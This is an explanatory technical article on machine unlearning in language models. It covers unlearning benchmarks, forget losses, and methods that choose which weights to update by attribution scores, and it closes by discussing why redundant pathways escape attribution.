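# Parameter attribution for machine unlearning and the problem of redundant circuits

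## What unlearning asks, and how weights are selected for it

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. Because there is no separate record to delete, removing a private person's details, a copyrighted novel or a virology protocol requires changing the weights without spoiling everything else that depends on them.

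Unlearning involves a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should keep performing. In the usual formulation, which *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) calls canonical, the updated model should behave as if it had never seen the forget set while staying useful on the rest.

In localised unlearning, researchers try to make a model unlearn something by changing only some of its weights. They choose those weights by attribution, which means scoring parts of the model by how much they contribute to the unwanted output. If a model has two or more parallel routes to the same output, each sufficient alone, scoring one part at a time can miss all of them.

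### The retrained model as a yardstick

The surest way to meet the definition is to discard the model and train a new one only on the retain set. This is exact unlearning, and early work stayed close to it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's short history begins with k-means clustering, where researchers proved that a model's behaviour after each deletion converges to that of a model retrained from scratch. SISA training (Sharding, Isolation, Slicing and Aggregation) then split the data into shards, so removing one item required retraining only a small part of the system. A third line of work attached statistical certificates to each removal, but worked only for linear and logistic regression.

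Retraining is impractical for language models. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the cost and to the difficulty of identifying which training documents carried the knowledge. Practical methods therefore approximate retraining by briefly fine-tuning the existing model, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced.

The retrained model survives as the thing to compare with. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, write the ideal as

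$$m(f_{\text{unlearn}}, D) \approx m(f_{\text{retrain}}, D)$$

for any dataset $D$ and any measurement $m$. It follows that zero is usually the wrong target. On their questions about news articles in the forget set, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers. A model that had never seen those articles still scored 33.1, presumably because a plausible guess shares some words with the truth. Plain gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, brought the score to 0.0. It also brought the score on the retain set to 0.0, so the "forgetting" was the ruin of the whole model.

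Researchers can produce a retrained model for such tests because they work on a small scale. They take a pretrained model that has not been trained on the test data, fine-tune one copy on the forget and retain sets together, and fine-tune a second copy on the retain set only. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this "fine-tuning-then-unlearning" in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They distinguish it from direct unlearning, where the model learned the target knowledge from many sources during pretraining. Researchers have no retrained copy to compare the result with in direct unlearning.

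### The joint objective and its forget losses

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(D_f;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(D_r;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is small when the model has lost the unwanted material. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is typically the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\lambda \geq 0$ scales it. Jia and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0$ the retain loss drops out, and the model's general performance drops badly. Researchers disagree mostly about the forget loss.

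Ordinary training lowers $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right text. **Gradient ascent** instead raises it on the forget set, and is called gradient difference when combined with a retain term. The problem is that $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so the optimiser can always raise it further. It is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent and three other simple methods in *TOFU*, and saw models start to produce gibberish after as few as two passes over the forget set, even with retain data included. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also tests a weighted variant, which multiplies the term for each token (a word or piece of a word) by a small power of the model's own probability for it, so that tokens that are already improbable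 count for less.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** puts a brake on gradient ascent by comparing the model with a frozen copy of its former self:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ controls how soon NPO weakens its updates. At the first step, the model and the frozen copy give the same probability, so the gradient of the loss is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the probability of a forgotten answer has fallen to a hundredth of its old value, NPO gives that answer's gradient only about 18% of the weight it has in gradient ascent if $\beta = 0.5$, the setting that Lee, Hwang and colleagues use. As $\beta$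 approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Li, Geng and colleagues cite a proof by NPO's inventors that it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

**Preference optimisation towards a refusal** trains the model to give a refusal in place of the original answer. Maini and colleagues pair each question in the forget set with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and train on those pairs with the ordinary loss, alongside the retain set. This loss has a lower bound, so training stabilises. They also tried the standard preference-learning loss, which sets the refusal against the original answer, and found it unstable. The method requires a forget set made of questions, and Jia and colleagues leave it out where the forget set is plain running text.

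**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works on the model's interior. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a layer and look at the hidden state there, the list of numbers that the model carries for each token from one layer to the next. They draw a random direction $u$ once, keep it fixed, and train the model so that hidden states on the forget set move towards $c \cdot u$, where $c$ is a scaling constant:

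$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\right\|_2^2$$

The retain loss has the same form, with the original model's hidden state $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ in place of $c\,u$. Later layers can make little use of the scrambled states. Li, Pan and colleagues found that updating the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. RMU is therefore a crude localised method, because it restricts the update to three layers without scoring the weights inside them.

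### TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature on these methods.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. Their first attempt, without those attributes, had produced many writers born around 1975 and book titles that kept repeating words like "echoes", "tides" and "whispers". Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for language models.

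Its main metric is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability of five false answers to a question divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer, with each probability corrected for length. The ratio is low for a model that has learned an author's biography, because the model gives the true answer a higher probability. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio on every question in the forget set, both for the unlearned model and for a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. They then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves, and call the p-value *forget quality*. A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the data. None of the four baseline methods exceeded 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even after ten epochs.

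*Model utility*, the other axis, is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures applied to each of three datasets: the retain set, questions about real authors, and questions about world facts. One low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

Jia and colleagues also report a "forget quality" on TOFU, but they define it as one minus the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with its own ratios on the retain set. Although higher is better under both definitions, the scores measure different things and are not comparable across papers that use different definitions.

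WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. Experts wrote questions close to the hazardous material and screened out sensitive items, which is why the benchmark is called a proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues use biology papers from PubMed and documents gathered from GitHub as the forget set, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They use the questions only to test whether the effect of unlearning carries over. They don't unlearn chemistry, because they doubt that doing so is worth the loss of general ability.

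The main metric is accuracy, and each question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. With RMU, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B on biosecurity fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, which cut its margin above chance from 38.7 points to 6.2, a loss of 84%. On cybersecurity, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. A score far below 25% would not be better, since a model can avoid the right answer that reliably only if it still has some information about it. To check for collateral damage, researchers use MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where Zephyr-7B slipped from 58.1% to 57.1%. The average drop was small, but the loss was larger in subjects close to the target, as RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this set-up, with the supplied documents as the text to forget, Wikipedia as the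 text to retain, and accuracy on WMDP and MMLU as the measures.

MUSE covers the case of a copyright holder or a news publisher, using two collections of text. In the first, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles from after August 2023, and the retain set is other articles of the same kind. In the second, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, at 1.1 million tokens, and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them, so a method has to remove the novels while keeping the encyclopedia's information about them.

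Lee, Huang and colleagues set six criteria. They measure verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one, and knowledge memory by comparing its answers to questions with the right answers. Both scores use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The knowledge score on the retain set doubles as the test of utility, and the last two criteria follow that utility as the forget set grows and as removal requests arrive one after another. The remaining criterion is privacy leakage. An attacker tries to tell forgotten passages from passages the model never saw, going by how probable the model finds them, and the metric compares the attacker's success rate (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC) with what a retrained model would allow:

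$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearn}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrain}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrain}}}$$

A good score is near zero, and a method can miss in either direction. On the news articles, NPO with one kind of retain term scored −95.8%, because the passages were still recognisable as training text. With another kind it scored +105.8%, because the model assigned them such abnormally low probabilities that they could be identified that way instead.

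### Score, mask, update

All the forget losses above can be applied to every weight at once. The argument for updating only selected weights is that a weight left unchanged cannot cause damage. In a table comparing ten categories of method, Li, Geng and colleagues rate only "locate-then-unlearn" high on both utility and robust forgetting, but they ran no experiments for the table. Lee, Hwang and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that the selected region causes the behaviour and focusing on more sophisticated ways to select it.

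The recipe has three steps. Researchers first give every candidate part a score for its involvement with the forget set. They then keep the highest-scoring fraction and record the choice as a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each selected part and a 0 for each of the others. Finally they minimise the joint objective as before, but only the selected weights may move:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{old}}$$

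The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Weights where the mask is 0 keep their old values. The mask doesn't depend on the forget loss, so the same mask can be used with gradient difference, NPO or a refusal loss.

A toy model with ten weights and invented numbers is enough to follow one step by hand. The mask keeps the top 20%, which is two weights, and each moves against its gradient with a step size of 0.1.

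| Weight | Old value | Score | Mask | Gradient of joint loss | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| w2 | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| w3 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| w4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| w5 | −0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| w6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| w7 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| w8 | −1.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| w9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
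| w10 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only w3 and w7 change. Without a mask, w5 would also have moved, from −0.9 to −1.05, because its gradient is the second largest in the table. The mask excludes it because its score is below the cutoff. The optimiser uses the same mask at every step, so w5 stays at −0.9 throughout. The fraction of weights to select is a judgement. Lee, Hwang and colleagues take the top 10%, while Jia and colleagues search for a suitable fraction on each task.

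### What can be selected

The toy model selects single weights, as WAGLE does. Larger units are also possible, and they follow the anatomy of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Many researchers take the MLP to be the main store of facts. Its output is a weighted sum,

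$$M = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

where (in this formula only) $m_i$ is a number that says how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input, and $v_i$ is a fixed list of weights, the neuron's value vector. A method can therefore select a whole neuron, with its incoming and outgoing weights, or only the value vector, the part that the neuron adds to the model's running computation. It can also select entire attention heads or entire layers.

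An edge is another kind of unit, the connection through which one component's output reaches another. Edges help show how a model arrives at an answer, not just which parts are active. But edges in a transformer have no weights of their own, so after finding an important one, researchers still have to choose which weights at its ends to change.

Methods are harder to compare when they score different units. WAGLE scores single weights, and another method, MemFlex, scores small add-on matrices known as LoRA modules. To compare them, Lee, Hwang and colleagues adapted both to score value vectors, and they concede that the adapted versions may not represent either design fairly.

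### Two families of attribution, and two routes to one answer

Scores come from two families of methods. *Gradient-based attribution* measures how the loss changes when a weight or neuron changes. The faster version uses the gradient at the model's current state, which one backward pass computes for all the weights. A more careful version sums gradients along a path. DEPN, a 2023 method for finding neurons that carry private data, does this while raising a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in a number of steps (20, for example).

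*Circuit-based attribution* looks for a circuit, a subgraph of components and connections that carries out the task. Researchers replace activations inside the model and observe how the answer changes, or estimate that effect from gradients. They then edit the weights in the circuit. Roughly speaking, a circuit shows how the signal reaches the output, while gradient scores show where the output is sensitive.

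Redundancy is a problem for both. An island with two bridges, either of which can carry all the traffic, illustrates why. An inspector closes each bridge in turn for a day and finds that just as many lorries reach the island. These tests suggest that neither bridge matters, although closing both would cut the island off. Another inspector, who only watches the traffic, might see every lorry take the north bridge out of habit and mark it as essential, even though the lorries would use the south bridge if the north one closed permanently.

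A language model has redundant pathways when two or more parallel routes can each produce the same output on their own. Suppose that in the toy model w3 and w5 lie on two such routes to a fact in the forget set, and the mask includes w3 but not w5. After many update steps, the route through w3 is gone but the route through w5 is unchanged, so the model can still give the answer unless the changes to w3 and w7 happen to block that route further downstream.

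## Gradient scores for individual weights: SalUn and WAGLE

The simplest gradient-based score for a weight is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The other gradient-based methods differ mainly in what they multiply that slope by. WAGLE, the most elaborate of them, also uses the retain set.

### SalUn: the size of the slope

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, worked with image classifiers and image generators. They compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set at the original weights $\theta_o$, ignore its sign, and select every weight whose gradient reaches a threshold $\tau$:

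$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|[\nabla \ell_f(\theta_o)]_i\right| \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

SalUn sets $\tau$ at the median, so the mask holds half of the weights. It then trains that half to give the forget images random wrong labels, while also training it normally on the retain set.

SalUn's main test used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images. The test compared each method with a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test images, and the result of an attack to identify which images the model was trained on. Random labelling without a mask differed from the retrained model by 7.15 points on average. Adding the mask reduced the gap to 1.15 points, compared with 2.26 for the best rival method.

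Nearly all of the improvement was in the attack results. The attack classed 12.9% of the forget images as unseen for the retrained model, 37.4% after random labelling of the whole network, and 14.4% with the mask, so the unmasked method had overshot the retrained model's figure. When the forget set grew to half of the training images, the mask still reduced the average gap from 6.65 to 2.65, but accuracy on the retain set fell to 94.3%, compared with 99.6% without the mask. SalUn's score ignores the retain set, so the mask can include weights needed to classify the retained images.

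The gradient alone also ignores a weight's size. If weights of 0.001 and 1 have the same gradient, SalUn gives them the same score, although halving the larger one would change the loss about a thousand times as much as halving the smaller one.

### DEPN: slopes along a path

The slope at a neuron's current activation can be a poor guide to the effect of switching the neuron off. Suppose the probability that a model outputs a private phone number rises by 0.5 for each unit of a neuron's activation, reaches 1 at an activation of 2, and then stays there. If the neuron's actual activation is 4, the slope there is zero, yet switching the neuron off would lower the probability from 1 to 0.

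Integrated gradients avoid this by sampling the slope all the way from zero to the actual activation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, score a neuron with actual activation $a$ as

$$\text{Att} = \frac{a}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial P(Y\mid X,\,z)}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z=\frac{j}{n}a}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the private text $Y$ after the context $X$, and $n=20$. In the example, about half of the steps find a slope of 0.5 and the rest find 0. The average is 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives 1, the whole of the drop. All the other neurons stay at their actual values throughout, however, so a second neuron that does the same job can still hide the effect.

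The idea comes from work on "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons that earlier researchers had linked to particular facts. Wu and colleagues speculated that specific neurons might also store private data, and they took their numerical approximation from Dai and colleagues' 2022 paper on knowledge neurons. The earlier methods handled only one token at a time, but a phone number takes several, so DEPN adds up the contributions of all of them. It then sets the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, with no further training.

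Wu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, an older language model with 36,864 MLP neurons, after training it on emails from the energy company Enron. They zeroed 200 neurons and measured the "exposure" of 20 phone numbers, a logarithmic score that falls by one point each time a phone number's rank among the possible candidates doubles. Exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78, so the true numbers ranked roughly 60 times lower. The model's perplexity on other emails, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

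A BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so DEPN removed about 42% of the excess exposure. Zeroing more neurons lowered the exposure further but raised the perplexity.

### DEL: reset, then finetune

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that memorisation of individual training examples is confined to a few neurons spread across a network's layers. Several early studies had placed it in the last layers. Their procedure finds the most critical channel (an image network's counterpart of a neuron) for one training image, resets it, and repeats the search until the network gets the image wrong.

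Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, found this procedure expensive, and it reset too few weights to unlearn well. Their own method, Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), keeps the underlying score but computes it for whole batches of images at once:

$$s_j = \left|\,[\theta_o]_j \cdot [\nabla \ell_f(\theta_o)]_j\,\right|$$

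This product is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. DEL averages the highest scores within each channel, ranks the channels, and selects from the top until it reaches a budget, which is 30% of the weights in the main experiments. It then resets the selected weights and finetunes them on the retain set. The finetuning uses no forget loss, so the forget set affects only the choice of weights.

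On CIFAR-10, with a forget set drawn from two of the ten classes, DEL's accuracy on the forget images differed from the retrained model's by 0.43 points, and SalUn's differed by 2.80. DEL's test accuracy was 2.23 points below the retrained model's, and SalUn's was 4.63 below. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The difference on the forget images was 0.78 points for DEL and 1.36 for SalUn's mask with the same reset and finetuning, but the error margins were 1.55 and 2.01. DEL also lost 5.20 points of test accuracy. Finetuning the whole network on the retain set lost only 0.54, although it forgot much less of the forget set.

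Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared DEL's and SalUn's masks, each selecting 16% of the weights, with random masks that matched their share of every layer. With DEL's mask, accuracy on the forget images differed from the retrained model's by 2.86 points, compared with 8.58 for its random counterpart. The differences for SalUn were 8.26 and 13.26 points. Choosing by score therefore helped both methods. But random channels in DEL's proportions did almost as well as the individual weights chosen by SalUn's score, so the shape of a mask also matters a good deal.

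The second control computed the scores on all the training data instead of the forget set. This made little difference for a forget set drawn at random from every class, where the gap was 1.69 points instead of 0.65. The scores mostly identified weights that matter to the training data in general. Scoring on the forget set had a clearer advantage when that set came from two classes, especially against the attack that detects training images. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Torkzadehmahani and colleagues leave language models out of scope.

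### Deriving WAGLE's score

Jia and colleagues designed WAGLE for language models, also in 2024. Their derivation begins by attaching a multiplier $\epsilon_i$ to each weight, which equals 1 in the original model. Setting $\epsilon_i = 1+\mu$ changes weight $i$ by a fraction $\mu$, so $\mu = 0.01$ increases the weight by 1% and $\mu=-1$ deletes it. The score should measure how much this change affects the forget loss.

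A change that ruins the model is of no use, so Jia and colleagues add a condition: after each change, the weights readjust to minimise the retain loss. This gives a problem with two levels, one inside the other:

$$\ell_f\big(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)\big)-\ell_f\big(\theta^*(\mathbf 1)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

The outer level measures the effect on forgetting, and the inner level finds the readjusted weights. When all multipliers are 1, the inner solution is taken to be the original model $\theta_o$.

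Nobody could solve the inner problem afresh for each of seven billion weights, so the next step is a linear approximation around $\epsilon = \mathbf 1$:

$$\ell_f\big(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)\big)-\ell_f\big(\theta^*(\mathbf 1)\big)\approx(\epsilon-\mathbf 1)^\top\,\frac{d\,[\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)]}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=\mathbf 1}\nabla\ell_f(\theta_o)$$

By the product rule, the derivative in the middle has two parts. One is the direct effect of the multiplier, $\mathrm{diag}(\theta_o)$, a matrix with the weights on its diagonal. The other is the readjustment, $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$. To find it, Jia and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of the retain loss is zero at a minimum and has to stay zero as $\epsilon$ varies. Differentiating that condition gives

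$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla_{\epsilon,\theta}\,\ell_r\,\big[\nabla_{\theta,\theta}\,\ell_r\big]^{-1}\approx-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\nabla\ell_r(\theta_o)\big)$$

The matrix in square brackets is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the retain loss for every pair of weights. For seven billion weights, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Jia and colleagues replace it with $\gamma I$, which assumes that every weight has the same curvature $\gamma$ and that weights don't interact. They also reduce the mixed derivative $\nabla_{\epsilon,\theta}\,\ell_r$ to the plain gradient.

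It remains to change one weight at a time, drop a term in $\mu^2$ and leave out the constant factor $\mu$:

$$S_i\;\propto\;[\theta_o]_i\,[\nabla\ell_f(\theta_o)]_i\;-\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,[\nabla\ell_r(\theta_o)]_i\,[\nabla\ell_f(\theta_o)]_i$$

WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of $S_i$. The first term of $S_i$ is the product that DEL uses, and the second estimates how the readjustment for the retain set affects the forget loss.

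The score depends heavily on the shortcuts, because solving the inner problem exactly would give every weight a score of zero. Suppose the retain loss is lowest when a weight is 2, and a multiplier of 1.1 raises it to 2.2. Readjustment lowers the underlying weight to 2/1.1, so the product is 2 again and the forget loss returns to its original value. The simplified mixed derivative omits the curvature term that produces this cancellation, so $S_i$ is better understood as a heuristic that combines two plausible signals than as a solution to the two-level problem.

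### Three weights and two values of γ

The table applies the formula to three invented weights.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Forget gradient | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Retain gradient | 0.01 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| SalUn's score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| First term of WAGLE's score | 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.27 |
| Product of the two gradients | 0.005 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| $S_i$ at $\gamma=100$ | 0.400 | 0.062 | −0.271 |
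| $S_i$ at $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.35 | 2.46 | −0.87 |

For B at $\gamma=0.1$, the calculation is $0.06-(-0.24)/0.1=2.46$. With $\gamma=100$ the order is A, C, B, the same as for DEL's product. With $\gamma=0.1$ the order is reversed, and B comes first because both of its gradients are large. So when $\gamma$ is small, the retain term can push weights that matter to the retain set to the top of the list instead of protecting them.

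Different values of $\gamma$ therefore rank the weights differently. Jia and colleagues use $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and WMDP, $10^4$ for removing the Harry Potter books and $10^6$ for reducing toxic output. They argue that $\gamma$ should be small when the retain set resembles the training data, as in TOFU, because the model is then already near a minimum of the retain loss, where gradients are small. At $10^{-6}$, the second term outweighs the first for any weight whose retain gradient is larger than a millionth of the weight. Jia and colleagues list the lack of a precise curvature estimate as one of WAGLE's limitations.

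### What WAGLE achieved

Jia and colleagues tested WAGLE with LLaMA2-7B-chat on TOFU, where the model had to forget 10% of the authors, and with Zephyr-7B on WMDP. In the table, "forgetting" is the average of four measures, including their own version of forget quality, and "utility" averages accuracy and word overlap on the other questions. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for the two WMDP columns.

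| Forget loss | Weights updated | TOFU forgetting | TOFU utility | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 24.5 | 90.4 | 63.9 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| Gradient difference | All | 51.6 | 81.2 | 33.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| Gradient difference | WAGLE | 53.5 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
| NPO | All | 95.8 | 56.2 | 33.2 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| NPO | WAGLE | 96.0 | 61.9 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 |
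| Refusal | All | 72.3 | 88.9 | – | – | – |
| Refusal | WAGLE | 74.2 | 89.4 | – | – | – |

The mask improved forgetting only slightly. Its clearest benefit was to general knowledge, where it preserved 10 to 13 points on MMLU. Other ways of choosing weights did worse. With masks based on pruning scores, which rank weights by their importance to the whole model, gradient difference had almost no effect on TOFU. The mask based on weight size scored 24.9 for forgetting, barely above the original model.

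RMU, which doesn't score weights, caused about as much forgetting as WAGLE on the same model and lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point. The comparison is rough because different groups ran the experiments, but WAGLE's advantage over updating every weight doesn't show that its weight scores are needed.

WAGLE is also barely localised. The best masks selected between 80% and 95% of the weights, depending on the forget loss. Any two 80% masks share at least 60% of the model's weights, which may be why random masks scored only 0.5 to 3.9 points lower on TOFU forgetting. At 80%, WAGLE selected relatively more weights in the MLPs and in the attention heads' value and output matrices, which carry content, and fewer in the query and key matrices, which determine where the heads attend. Computing the mask took about four minutes, compared with 30 for the unlearning itself.

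### What the scores take for granted

All of these scores except DEPN, which samples several points, estimate the effect of a large change from the slope at a single point. For example, if a weight is 0.8 and its gradient is 0.5, the linear estimate is that resetting the weight to zero lowers the loss by 0.4. But if the second derivative is 2, the curvature adds 0.64, and the loss rises by 0.24. Unlearning moves weights over many steps, and DEL resets them outright, so the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss where they end up.

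Each score also covers only one weight or neuron. WAGLE approximates the Hessian as $\gamma I$, which leaves out every interaction between weights, and adding the scores of two weights does not give the effect of changing both. If two pathways are redundant, the gradient for each can vanish.

*LACUNA* (2026) calls it circular to judge a localisation method against a target defined by another attribution method, since this measures only whether the two methods agree.

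### The superposition objection

A mask also relies on each weight having a single role, either for the forget set or for the rest. Networks often use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the hidden state. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines two entities, such as two people, as superposed if the hidden states they evoke align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. An update aimed at one then shifts the other as well. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, as a result, removing single elements of the activations still disrupts unrelated knowledge.

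*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) extends this into an objection to weight scores in general. It directly criticizes FILA and VILA, two methods based on Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient. FILA divides each weight's Fisher information on the forget set by its Fisher information on the retain set. If a weight serves both sets, no such score can separate its two roles. The same objection applies to WAGLE. Its retain gradient may show that a weight is shared, but the mask must still include or exclude the whole weight.

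Two concepts that share the same entries of a hidden state can sometimes still be separated by direction. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and a concept to forget lies along (0.6, 0.8) while a concept to keep lies along (0.8, −0.6). Deleting the first entry removes 36% of the squared length of the concept to forget and 64% of that of the concept to keep. But the two directions are at right angles, so an update that removes everything along (0.6, 0.8) leaves the concept to keep intact.

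Xiao and colleagues' method, ReGLU, looks for such directions. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains a small LoRA add-on $BA$. First it collects the layer's outputs on samples from both sets and combines their covariance matrices:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\Delta=(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{Cov}_F-\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}_R$$

The subscripts $F$ and $R$ stand for the forget and retain sets, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in which outputs are strong on the forget set and weak on the retain set. ReGLU initialises the add-on in those directions. During training, an extra loss $\|B^\top P\|_F^2$ penalises overlap between $B$ and $P$, the main directions of the retain set's outputs.

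All the methods in the comparison had to keep at least 95% of the original model's utility. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B and a bounded forget loss, ReGLU reached an average forget quality of −2.4 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better, against −6.9 for FILA and −7.2 for VILA. With gradient difference, the gap was smaller, with −8.9 for ReGLU, −9.7 for FILA and −10.3 for VILA. On WMDP with gradient difference, ReGLU lowered average accuracy over biosecurity and cybersecurity from 54.6% to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for VILA and 50.2% for FILA. Accuracy was 39.9% with only ReGLU's starting directions and 40.4% with only its extra loss, so both parts contributed.

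These results support ReGLU more than they support the objection. Xiao and colleagues offer superposition as a hypothesis about why the older methods struggle, and they compare ReGLU only with other methods that train LoRA matrices. WAGLE with gradient difference averaged 31.3% on the same two subjects while keeping 95% of the MMLU score, although it updated far more weights. Without the extra loss, ReGLU's updates were no closer to perpendicular to the retain set's directions than VILA's, which start from weight scores. Also, no choice of directions can fully separate more concepts than the hidden state has entries. A hidden state with two entries, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third concept must overlap with at least one of the others.

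Attempts to undo unlearning also suggest that shared representations matter. Sondej (2026) argues in *RepSelect* that existing methods edit representations shared by the forget and retain sets, which an attacker can easily restore by finetuning. RepSelect removes the top principal components of the weight gradients before each update, so that the update concentrates on what is specific to the forget set. After an attacker retrained the model, the remaining drop in the probability of the forgotten answers from its original level was 4 to 40 times as large as with five common methods. These included gradient difference, NPO and RMU, but no method that selects individual weights by attribution.

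## Why two pathways that do the same job escape attribution: the OR gate

An OR gate is a point in a circuit that stays active as long as at least one of its inputs is active. Redundant pathways form an OR gate where they meet, because either one alone can keep the next component active. Methods that change one part of a model at a time can therefore miss both pathways. This problem affects weight scores such as SalUn's and WAGLE's as well as circuit-search methods.

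### Activation patching in two directions

Circuit-based attribution relies on activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts that handle the landmark, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test does not pick out components that merely handle English sentences. Setting an activation to zero is cruder, because it removes everything the component contributes.

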